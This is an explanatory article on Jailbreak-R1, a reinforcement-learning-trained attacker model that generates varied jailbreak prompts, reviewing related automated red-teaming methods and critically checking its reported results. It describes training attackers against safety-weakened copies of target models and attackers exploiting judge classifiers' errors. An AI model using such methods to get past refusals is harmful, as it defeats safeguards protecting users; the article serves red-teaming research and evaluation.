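# Jailbreak-R1: training a language model by reinforcement learning to find varied jailbreaks

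## Training one model to attack another, 2022 to early 2025

Jailbreak-R1 is a language model that writes prompts meant to make other language models answer requests they would normally refuse. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Their scoring favours prompts that work and, among those, prompts that differ from one another. They rewarded difference because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it, a problem this approach has had from the start.

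Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a chatbot to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. Red teaming is the broader practice of attacking a system to find its failures before others do. A red team may use jailbreaks, but it may also ask ordinary questions and check whether the chatbot insults someone or gives out a stranger's phone number.

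Much of this work was first done by hand, which left gaps. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but took it down in 2016 after users found one the company had missed and provoked Tay into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that human annotators cost too much to write test questions in the number and variety needed to catch such oversights, and had a language model write them instead. They also pointed out that an attacker needs only one prompt that works, while the developer has to defend against all of them. A developer therefore gains little more from a thousand versions of the same successful prompt than from one.

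### The loop and its objective

Most later methods for training attackers use the same loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, and the target model, the one under test, answers it. A judge, either a classifier or another language model, scores how harmful the answer is. That score is the reward used to update the attacker before the next round. The attacker needs access only to the target's replies, not to its inner workings.

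In symbols, training looks for the attacker π that maximises

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is the target's reply, R(y) is the judge's score for it, and E is the average over the prompts the attacker writes and the replies they draw. π₀ is the attacker as it stood before this training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained attacker's probabilities have drifted from those of π₀. It is zero when the two models would write every text with the same probability, and β sets the price of drift.

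The penalty keeps the prompts readable, since π₀ learned to write from human text and is very unlikely to produce gibberish. It also keeps the attacker from settling on a single prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best possible language model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or divides it among outputs that tie. Neither wider exploration nor a flawless judge would change this. With the penalty, the best model writes an output x with probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(R/β), so every output π₀ could write keeps some probability.

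The size of that share depends heavily on β. Suppose π₀ is equally likely to write two prompts, and one scores 0.9 and the other 0.8. With β at 1, the ideal trained attacker writes the better prompt about 1.1 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it does so 2.7 times as often. With β at 0.01, the penalty is so weak that the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and the attacker repeats the better prompt almost every time despite the small difference in score.

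Later theoretical work supports this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward less varied outputs to the expected-reward objective itself. The penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it, and only when carefully tuned. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that, in planning tasks, variety keeps falling without the penalty, while adding it preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy.

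### Forty per cent success, and one idea

Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. The attacker was also Gopher, and it wrote opening questions meant to draw offensive replies. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that they had trained to recognise offensive remarks in conversation.

They tried four ways of producing such questions. In zero-shot generation, Gopher continued a one-line instruction to list questions, and 18,444 of the half a million it wrote (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Few-shot generation added some of those questions to the instruction as examples, favouring successful ones. Supervised learning trained the attacker to imitate the successful questions. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and ran the loop with three different penalty strengths.

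They measured repetition with self-BLEU, which scores how much of each text's wording, in short runs of words, also appears in the other texts in the set. "How do I bake bread at home?" and "How do I fix bikes at home?" overlap heavily on this measure because they share five of their seven words. On the scale below, a higher number means more repetition.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
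|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

With the strong penalty, the trained attacker roughly matched the human adversaries in both success rate and variety. Relaxing the penalty tripled its success rate but made its questions much less varied. At the weakest setting, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it tended to produce a bad reply. This is mode collapse, the tendency of a model trained for reward to repeat a few outputs that score well.

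Perez and colleagues suggested using several methods together, with the varied ones providing coverage and the trained ones imitating a determined adversary. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether one attacker could do both.

### Paying for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, thought that reinforcement learning could produce varied attacks if the objective rewarded variety. The standard objective does not favour prompts the attacker has not tried before, so even an attacker that keeps some randomness can go on repeating the same few prompts. They did not think that raising the KL penalty would solve this, because the penalty ties the attacker to a starting model that may be poor at attacking.

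They added two kinds of term to the reward. An entropy bonus keeps the attacker's choices random by rewarding prompts to which it gave a low probability. Two novelty rewards compare each new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written since training began, so the reward for a trick falls each time the attacker reuses it. One of these, negative self-BLEU, penalises wording reused from earlier prompts.

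The other measure penalises prompts that are close in meaning to earlier ones. A separate model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings, and is close to 1 for near-paraphrases and close to 0 for unrelated texts. "How do I bake bread at home?" and "What is the recipe for a loaf?" have no word in common, so self-BLEU treats them as quite different, but their cosine similarity should be high. The reverse is true of the bread and bicycle questions. Using both measures blocks the easiest ways of making a prompt seem new. Jailbreak-R1 later adopted the pair, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) applies it to a pool of attacks that have already succeeded.

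The attacker in these experiments was a small model, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic replies as plain reinforcement learning, with far more varied prompts. Against two models that follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies as well, presumably because varied prompts find weaknesses that repetitive ones miss. Hong and colleagues also found that no setting of the KL penalty matched their method on both success and variety. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly helped but still fell well short of it. The entropy bonus on its own left self-BLEU diversity unchanged, which supports their claim that the attacker needs a memory of what it has tried.

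The curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts that made Llama-2-7b-chat give replies a classifier labelled toxic. This is the paper's most striking claim, because Meta had trained the model heavily for safety. It gave no toxic replies in Meta's own evaluation, and 16 people who each spent five minutes trying to provoke it also failed. But the claim is weaker than it looks, because the examples in the paper are mostly muddled, over-cautious answers to harmless questions. In one, which the classifier rated 85% likely to be toxic, the model gives the silly answer that a child cannot do anything for a parent. The attacker may have been finding the classifier's mistakes at least as often as the model's.

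### Sampling by reward, and splitting the task

Other groups soon compared the novelty reward with their own methods, and it did worse in their tests. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward instead of maximising reward. A prompt with twice the reward appears twice as often, but the other still appears. Against safety-trained targets, where successful prompts are rare, this alone did poorly, with 12% of prompts drawing a toxic reply from Google's Gemma-2b-it. So they added a second stage that took little extra computation. They trained the original attacker to imitate all the high-scoring prompts found during training, with equal weight, which raised the rate to 85%. Plain reinforcement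 learning reached 98% with practically a single prompt, which failed completely on nine of ten other models. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked between 23% and 77% of the time on all ten. The novelty-reward attacker found nothing that worked on Gemma or on Llama-2-7b-chat, the same model from which Hong and colleagues had reported 196 successes. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier as judge, which may account for part of the gap, and they were running a rival's method whose reward weights, as Hong and colleagues concede, can need retuning for each target. The novelty-reward method was still a standard point of comparison two years later, when *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) ran it beside Jailbreak-R1.

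*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits red teaming into two steps. A language model first produces a long, varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion for judging whether the target's reply met it. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker on those goals. Much of the variety comes from the goals, so training only has to preserve it. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, seeing its earlier ones each time, and gets a higher reward for an attempt that differs from the most similar earlier one. One version removes the part of each prompt's embedding that encodes the goals before comparing prompts, to reward changes of tactic rather than topic. Beutel and colleagues also had to penalise length, because the attacker could easily make a prompt count as different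 by padding it with arbitrary text.

The concern with tactics was well founded, because two prompts can get low similarity scores even when they use the same trick, such as asking for a bread recipe and asking for bicycle repairs, both in the voice of a pirate. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, reports that trained attackers could still satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies.

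### From any toxic reply to a chosen goal

Beutel and colleagues' tests on GPT-4 Turbo show a further difficulty. The middle columns below give a diversity score based on cosine similarity (higher is more varied) and the share of attacks that led to a reply OpenAI's moderation classifier marked as unsafe in any way. The last column gives the share that achieved the attacker's assigned goal.

| Attacker | Diversity | Any unsafe reply | Set goal achieved |
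|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 1% | not reported |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Generated goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |
| Generated goals, several attempts, tactics only | 0.14 | 79% | 3% |

Plain reinforcement learning repeats the 2022 result in a more extreme form. The curiosity-driven attacker falls between the extremes, but its success varied enormously over three training runs, and Beutel and colleagues found its prompts "fairly uniform to the human eye" regardless of their diversity score. Their own attackers recovered a good part of the lost variety with a modest drop in success, but seldom achieved their assigned goals. The reward averaged one score for meeting the specific goal and another for drawing any unsafe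 response, and training mostly raised the second.

In most earlier work, this would hardly have counted as a failure. Perez, Hong, Lee and their colleagues were looking for any offensive or toxic reply, so an attacker could move to whatever subject the target handled worst. Jailbreak research usually starts from an attack goal, a particular harmful request, and counts an attack as successful only if the target answers that request. Guo and colleagues do the same. Their objective has the same form as the one above, except that the attacker writes a prompt for a given goal and the judge checks the reply against that goal. They argue that earlier attackers' reliance on toxicity classifiers had limited the scope of the prompts.

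An attacker with a fixed goal can't make its prompts look varied by changing the subject, but its prompts for that goal can still become more alike. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this by training an attacker on a set list of harmful requests and rewarding it only for success. The training used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), also used in Jailbreak-R1, which scores each prompt against others written for the same goal. In two of three runs, the prompts for each goal grew more varied at first. By the end of training, all three attackers had lost between 37% and 39% of their original variety, while their first-try success rates had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The test covered only 26 goals, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, but the three runs agree closely.

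## How Jailbreak-R1 was trained

Guo and colleagues trained their attacker with the same algorithm as Tava, but they prepared it before this training and rewarded it for variety as well as success. They released Jailbreak-R1 on 1 June 2025. Six of the nine authors (Weiyang Guo, Zesheng Shi, Zhuo Li, Xuebo Liu, Min Zhang and Jing Li) worked at the Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen. Yequan Wang worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Wenya Wang at Nanyang Technological University, and Fangming Liu at Peng Cheng Laboratory.

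Jailbreak-R1's training was designed to overcome three obstacles. An ordinary language model knows little about jailbreaks, so its early attacks are poor. Reinforcement learning then tends to converge on the few attacks that work. And against a well-defended target almost nothing works at first, so the attacker gets hardly any reward to learn from. In training, the attacker first imitates existing jailbreaks, then practises writing varied prompts that keep to the attack's goal, and only then is rewarded for successful attacks, against weakened copies of the target.

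### What it took from DeepSeek-R1

The "R1" refers to DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Jailbreak-R1 similarly writes out a strategy for the given goal before it writes the attack prompt. It was also trained with DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO.

Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually needed a second network, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. An output that beat the prediction became more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save the cost of that network. The model writes a group of outputs for the same question, and the group's average reward takes the place of the prediction. Each output then gets a score called its advantage:

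advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an attacker writes six prompts for one goal. Two succeed and get a reward of 1, and the other four get 0. The average reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each success has an advantage of about +1.4 and each failure about −0.7. If only one prompt succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.2, so GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

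Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the reward, so a lone success among five zeros gets a normalized score of +2.2 whether its reward was 1 or 0.5. A variety bonus given only to successful prompts therefore has no effect unless the group contains at least two successes.

DeepSeek trained two models this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement alone, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a "cold start" on thousands of worked examples. Guo and colleagues copied this arrangement. Jailbreak-R1 starts with imitation, while a variant called Jailbreak-R1-Zero goes through only the two reinforcement stages.

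Jailbreak-R1 has to rely on learned judges, because no fixed rule can determine whether a reply is harmful and on topic. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek checked answers with fixed rules instead, because it had found that models learn to exploit neural-network judges. Jailbreak-R1 therefore runs the same risk as Hong and colleagues' attacker of earning reward for a judge's mistakes.

### Imitation, then practice without a target

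For the imitation stage, Guo and colleagues collected existing jailbreaks, discarded those that no longer matched their goals and kept a varied selection. They then had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write new attacks modelled on these examples, each preceded by reasoning. They trained the same model, as the attacker, to reproduce this reasoning and these attacks.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence on whether an attacker needs an imitation stage. A model stripped of its refusals is still a poor attacker. One such model with 14 billion parameters succeeded on 23% of goals against GPT-4.1 when it had a single message per attempt, while a model of the same size and family trained with GRPO reached 79%. So attacking takes skill as well as willingness. But the paper's trained attackers learned that skill through reinforcement learning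 with no imitation stage, and one of them started from a success rate near zero.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that those attackers came to use only a narrow set of framings, and that two published remedies, which keep the choice of individual words more random, did little to fix this. This suggests that imitation matters more for variety than for success. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the attacker already writes occasionally, so a wider range of attacks at the start gives it more to strengthen.

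Research on mathematics supports the same idea. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed models a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, trained them with GRPO, then repeated the cycle with harder problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved was 10.3 percentage points higher than for models trained with GRPO alone. Ordinary training had barely changed that share. The gain comes from the whole cycle, so it can't be attributed to the worked solutions alone.

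In the next stage, the warm-up, Jailbreak-R1 trains without a target model. It writes several prompts for each goal and is rewarded for staying on goal and for variety. A small classifier checks whether each prompt still matches its goal. Without this check, the attacker could make its prompts look varied by changing the subject. Later, when training against real targets, it could also learn to request something milder that the target would answer willingly. Beutel and colleagues' attackers had drifted from their goals in roughly this way.

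The warm-up risks rewarding varied prompts that don't work. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with an attacker that spreads its attack over several messages. It normally rewards variety only when the target's reply is harmful enough. Without that condition, the variety score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the share of first attempts that succeeded fell from 67% to 41%. The test covered only 30 goals, and the attacker was earning the variety and success rewards at the same time. In Jailbreak-R1, the success reward comes after the warm-up, so the attacker has a chance to unlearn varied prompts that fail.

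### Paying for rank

The diversity reward compares the prompts in one group, using self-BLEU for wording and cosine similarity for meaning. It ranks the prompts that stayed on goal by how little they resemble the others, and spaces their rewards evenly from 0 to 1. The table gives the rewards for two example groups, each with five of six prompts on goal and made-up dissimilarity scores.

| Prompt | Dissimilarity, five near-copies | Dissimilarity, five very different prompts | Diversity reward in either group |
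|---|---|---|---|
| Most like the others | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Least like the others | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Off goal | not ranked | not ranked | 0 |

Using ranks keeps the reward in the same range whatever the similarity measures produce, so it does not need rescaling for each new target. Ranking also prevents one bizarre prompt from outweighing the rest.

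The last column shows the weakness. The reward depends on the order of the ranks, not on how different the prompts are, so five near-copies receive the same rewards as five very different prompts. The rewards add up to 2.5 in both groups, so an attacker cannot raise its average diversity reward by becoming more varied, and a steady average during training does not show that variety is holding up. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment by Guo and colleagues. The reward still has some use, because the prompt that stands out most receives more than the others, which moves the attacker away from whatever it writes most often. But this effect is equally strong whether the prompt stands out by a new tactic or by two changed words.

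Rewarding distance instead of rank would not fully solve this, because GRPO rescales rewards anyway. If the diversity reward were the only one, both columns of dissimilarity scores in the table would give the five ranked prompts the same set of advantages. Song and colleagues address this by setting a minimum for the number they divide by, so that tiny differences stay small.

Song and colleagues also argue that a distance like Jailbreak-R1's mostly measures topic. In their tests, pairs of prompts that shared both goal and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it only to 0.65, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. Their conclusion seems too strong for prompts that are competing within one group. Those prompts all share a goal, which raises their similarities together, and a shift that affects every prompt equally doesn't change their ranks.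 The objection is still partly right, because a prompt can score as unusual simply by mentioning the goal more faintly than the others do. When Song and colleagues removed the goal from the embeddings before comparing prompts, their variety score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, but first-try success fell by four percentage points.

A larger gap is that Jailbreak-R1's formula compares prompts only within the same group. The novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues compared each prompt with those from all of training so far, but Jailbreak-R1's formula doesn't penalise repeating an attack from earlier in training or reusing it on the next goal. An attacker with a few tricks could spread them over the prompts in each group and keep earning the same rewards until training ended. This too is inferred from what the formula permits, and the attacker may have done better in practice.

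Song and colleagues' reward combines both kinds of comparison. Their variety score was 0.26 with both, 0.22 with the group comparison alone and 0.21 with the past-prompt comparison alone. First-try success was also highest with both. On 30 goals, the difference between 0.22 and 0.21 means little, but the advantage of using both is larger.

### Making the target easier

In the final stage, the attacker trains against a target model, which is difficult because rewards are rare. If all six prompts in a group fail, each gets a reward of 0 and the average is 0, so every advantage is also 0. The attacker then can't learn which prompt came closest to succeeding. Only the KL penalty, which GRPO applies separately from the reward, still affects the attacker, pulling it back towards its starting point.

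Such groups are common when the target is strong. If each prompt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, all six fail 94% of the time. At 10% they all fail 53% of the time, and at 50% only 2% of the time. Six successes with equal rewards also give advantages of 0, so GRPO learns most often when prompts succeed about half the time. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models did worse at points in training where they failed more problems outright, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever the cause.

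Guo and colleagues made success more common by training the attacker against weakened copies of the target. They trained each copy a little further to partly undo its safety training, to a different degree in each. The attacker started on the weakest copy and moved to stronger ones as it improved. Some prompts that would have failed against the original worked against these copies, so groups contained both successes and failures. When they trained the attacker against the original target from the start, the reward did not rise steadily.

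*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), later published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, had used a weakened target five months before Jailbreak-R1. Its attacker is trained against the original target and one weakened copy at the same time. The attacker earns 0 if both refuse, 1 if only the weakened copy gives a harmful answer and 2 if both do. Its reward therefore depends on the original target throughout training, whereas an attacker trained against weakened copies one after another may first learn tricks that work only on the weakest.

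A weakened copy is a useful guide only if its weak spots include those of the original, and too much weakening damages the model in ways unrelated to safety. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for cases where a safer copy gave a harmful answer and a supposedly weaker one did not, and they stopped weakening before such reversals became frequent. Attacks trained with copies weakened beyond that point did no better against the original.

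There are other ways to get a training signal from failed groups. A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but at a 1% success rate even 64 prompts all fail about half the time, and each prompt requires a query to the target. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Training then discourages every prompt in a failed group, though the group still contains no example of one that works. Bullwinkel and colleagues had their judge grade replies on a scale and score the attack prompts separately, so that some failures counted as better than others. An advantage of their approach is that it doesn't require a weakened copy. Weakening a model by further training requires access to its weights, so Guo and colleagues' method can train directly only against models whose weights are available,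 and its attacks have to transfer to other models.

Weakened targets may also reduce the variety of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their own weakened targets separately from the rest of their method, on ten models. Success rates were higher than with plain reinforcement learning on all ten. The largest gain was from 6% to 25%, and the smallest was less than a percentage point. On seven of the ten, however, the attacker's strategies became more alike. More frequent success gives the attacker more chances to settle on whatever worked first, and Jailbreak-R1 relies on its diversity reward to prevent that.

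## The results its authors reported in June 2025

Guo and colleagues concluded from their own tests that Jailbreak-R1 balances success and variety better than existing methods. Its lead was large in success but only about 6% over the strongest rival in variety, and two features of the test may have favoured their model.

The test goals came from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 510 harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. Of these, 400 are text-only, and 200 of the 400 neither come with a document nor ask for copyrighted material. The test probably used these 200, because the reported success rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 goals. HarmBench also supplies the classifier that judges the replies. It counts a reply as a success if the target clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the content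 is wrong, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's safety separately from its competence.

The eight targets included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Attackers had five attempts per goal, and the success rate is the share of goals on which at least one attempt worked. Song and colleagues tested Jailbreak-R1 in 2026 and found that the number of attempts allowed matters a good deal to its success rate.

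Guo and colleagues compared Jailbreak-R1 with seven other methods. In PAIR and TAP, an attacker model repeatedly revises its prompt after seeing the target's replies. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and AdvPrompter trains a model to write text that is added to the end of the harmful request. Guo and colleagues class the other three, GPO, ArrAttack and AutoDAN-Turbo, as automated red teaming like their own. GPO trains an attacker and a defender against each other, and ArrAttack trains a model to write prompts that get past defences. AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a library of strategies that have raised its score and looks up the ones that worked against similar replies.

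The list leaves out the diversity-seeking attackers of Hong, Lee, Beutel and their colleagues, so the results can't show whether Jailbreak-R1 handles the trade-off better than the earlier methods designed for it.

### Success and diversity

The first five rows below give attack success rates, and the last gives diversity on a scale where Jailbreak-R1 scores 100. Zero's diversity score comes from the 10.7% drop that Guo and colleagues report when they leave out imitation.

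| | Jailbreak-R1 | Jailbreak-R1-Zero | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 53.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.5% | 53.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Average over all eight targets | 65.2% | 55.9% | 52.3% |
| Diversity | 100 | about 89 | about 94 |

AutoDAN-Turbo was the strongest competing method on average, and Jailbreak-R1 beat it on all four of these targets. If the test had 200 goals, Jailbreak-R1 led by ten goals on Qwen2.5-7B, which could easily be chance, and by 40 on Llama-2-7B, which is too many to attribute to chance.

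Zero's success rate averages 9.3 percentage points below the full model's, which Guo and colleagues describe as only marginally lower. That gap is larger than Zero's 3.6-point lead over AutoDAN-Turbo. Zero's prompts may also have been slightly less varied than AutoDAN-Turbo's, even though Zero's training rewarded variety.

The authors also ran a test with up to 20 queries per goal, in which Jailbreak-R1's success rate kept rising and stayed above the other methods'. They attribute the other methods' poorer results to a lack of new ideas in later attempts. That may be right for some methods, but it is a weak explanation for AutoDAN-Turbo, whose prompts were nearly as varied as Jailbreak-R1's.

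A comparison like this depends on how well the researchers ran the competing methods. In Liu, Li and colleagues' own evaluation, AutoDAN-Turbo could refine its attack up to 150 times per goal, and it succeeded on 60.5% to 62.6% of goals against Llama-3-8B. In Guo and colleagues' test, it had five attempts and succeeded on 34.5%. Having fewer attempts probably explains much of that drop. But against Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 45.5% of goals in Guo and colleagues' test and at most 36.6% in its own paper. PAIR and TAP also did much better against that model in the same test, at 31.5% and 39.0%, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues list both at 9.3%.

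So Guo and colleagues do not seem to have consistently put rival methods at a disadvantage. But the mismatches show that a success rate means little outside the test that produced it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks just by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

### What each stage added

Imitation made the clearest difference. It substantially raised both success and diversity at the start, and the model trained without it ended with less of both. Guo and colleagues report that success fell by 10.1% without imitation, which doesn't quite match their averages. Those fell from 65.19% to 55.87%, a drop of 9.3 percentage points, or 14% in relative terms.

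The warm-up reduced the number of attempts needed and made the finished attacker slightly more varied, but it barely changed the success rate. Guo and colleagues say the warm-up taught the attacker to keep its prompts on goal, so it wasted fewer of them. But this stage rewards both staying on goal and variety, so removing the whole stage doesn't show how much the diversity reward contributed.

The only evidence that the weakened copies of the target helped is that reward rose steadily in training with them but not without them. This shows that they made training easier, but not how much they added to the final success rate.

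Having the model write out a strategy before the prompt helped only after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model presumably has no useful strategies to write down, so reasoning alone does not explain the results.

After the early gain from imitation, further training raised success and lowered diversity, so Jailbreak-R1 still faced the old trade-off, though from a better starting point. Tava (2026) suggests why in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. When Tava rewarded an attacker only for success, prompts close to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than prompts close to earlier failures. Such an attacker keeps gaining by staying near what has already worked, so a diversity reward has to outweigh that gain throughout training.

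*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity reward sometimes produced an attacker that was more varied and more successful on unfamiliar kinds of goals. The reward also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed into very poor attackers.

Guo and colleagues also trained the finished model further against Llama-2-7B. Its success rate rose by 3.8% against that model and also rose against Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, but fell by 4.3% against Llama-3-8B. The researchers conclude that different models have different weaknesses, which is plausible, but these changes are too small to establish it. The 3.8% looks like a relative gain, since a rise from 65.5% to 68.0% would produce it, and with 200 goals that rise is a difference of five goals.

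### Checking the headline claims

Guo and colleagues claim that their approach beat other methods in efficiency by an average of 28%, measured by the number of attempts a successful jailbreak needed. They list six rivals, at 2.42, 2.34, 2.23, 3.46, 2.60 and 2.27 attempts, which average 2.55. Jailbreak-R1 needed 2.05:

(2.55 − 2.05) ÷ 2.55 = 20% fewer attempts

Zero needed 1.72, or 33% fewer. Neither figure is 28%. ArrAttack, which was slow at 3.46, also raises the average a lot. Without it, Jailbreak-R1's reduction falls to 14%.

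Another problem is that the measure seems to leave out failures. PAIR failed on 58% of goals, so its average would have been at least 3.3 instead of 2.34 if each failure had counted as five attempts. An attacker can therefore look efficient by succeeding only on easy goals. Counting failures as five attempts gives rough averages of 3.1 for Jailbreak-R1, 3.2 for Zero and 3.7 for AutoDAN-Turbo. Jailbreak-R1 then no longer looks less efficient than Zero, and it keeps a useful lead over AutoDAN-Turbo, its strongest rival.

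The other headline figure is a 40% gain in diversity over "other automated red teaming methods". Jailbreak-R1's diversity score is about 38% higher than the average for all seven rivals, which is close to that figure. But Guo and colleagues class four of those rivals separately as jailbreak attacks. The gain is about 19% over the three they class as automated red teaming, and about 6% over AutoDAN-Turbo alone. The 6% figure matters most for the trade-off, since it is easy to be more varied than a method that was not very varied or successful.

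The success rates contain a smaller error. The average of 22.18% listed for AutoDAN does not match its results on the individual targets. This does not affect the comparison with AutoDAN-Turbo, which is a different method.

### Test goals in the training pool

Guo and colleagues collected 7,000 attack goals for training and list 397 of them as coming from HarmBench. (Their table also lists 152 of HarmBench's 510 goals as discarded, which would leave 358.) If 397 is right, the training pool lacks only 113 HarmBench goals, so it includes at least 287 of the 400 text goals. Guo and colleagues do not say that they kept the test goals out of training. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 HarmBench goals for developing attacks and forbid tuning on the other 410 or on goals that mean the same thing.

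If the test goals did stay in the training data, Jailbreak-R1 may have trained on them, and some of its lead would come from familiarity. AutoDAN-Turbo, one of the rival methods, also learns on HarmBench goals before the final test in its standard procedure. When Liu, Li and colleagues applied its strategies to goals from other collections, success fell by less than 4%. This is some evidence that general tricks carry over to new goals, though a trained model could depend more on familiar goals than a library of strategies does.

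Memorised prompts are also unlikely to explain all of the results. HarmBench supplied under 6% of the pool, and a prompt that worked on a weakened copy in training still had to work on GPT-4o or Claude.

### The same judge in training and testing

In the documentation for their code, Guo and colleagues name HarmBench's classifier as the judge for the final training stage. They used the same classifier to score the test. If the attacker learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the test counted those mistakes as successes.

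Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated this. They forbid optimising against the test classifier and provide a second classifier, built on a different model, for training. On about 600 replies that people had labelled, the test classifier made 41 errors and the second one 51, with only 26 in common. An attacker that learned to exploit the second classifier's mistakes would therefore lose much of the benefit in the test.

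Even without such training, the test classifier somewhat overcounts harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared its verdicts with human labels on 596 replies. The classifier caught 97.4% of the replies that people considered harmful, but people agreed with only 83.5% of its harmful verdicts, so about one in six reported successes was false.

An equal share of false successes for every method would lower all the scores without changing their order. The ranking is in danger only if Jailbreak-R1 has more of them than its rivals. Suppose 83.5% of AutoDAN-Turbo's successes were genuine. Jailbreak-R1's average lead would disappear if only 67% of its own were:

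52.3 × 0.835 ÷ 65.2 = 0.67

A gap of that size would be large but possible. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) checked four automated judges, including this one, against human labels and found that judges' errors account for part of the success of many attacks. They warn that using a judge's feedback to improve an attack tends to increase this effect. Their most alarming result, that judges did little better than chance, should be discounted somewhat because they labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right.

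In one example that Guo and colleagues print, the target model condemns the request, then offers what it describes as a purely educational scenario with no real harmful material. The classifier counts this as a successful jailbreak, but a human reader might well not.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* provides evidence on the other side. Its attackers were trained with language-model judges, yet they still did better than untrained ones when a different set of detectors scored them. Its authors found no significant examples of attackers exploiting the judge. However, they varied the judging instructions and credit this with part of the protection, whereas Jailbreak-R1 learned from a single fixed classifier.

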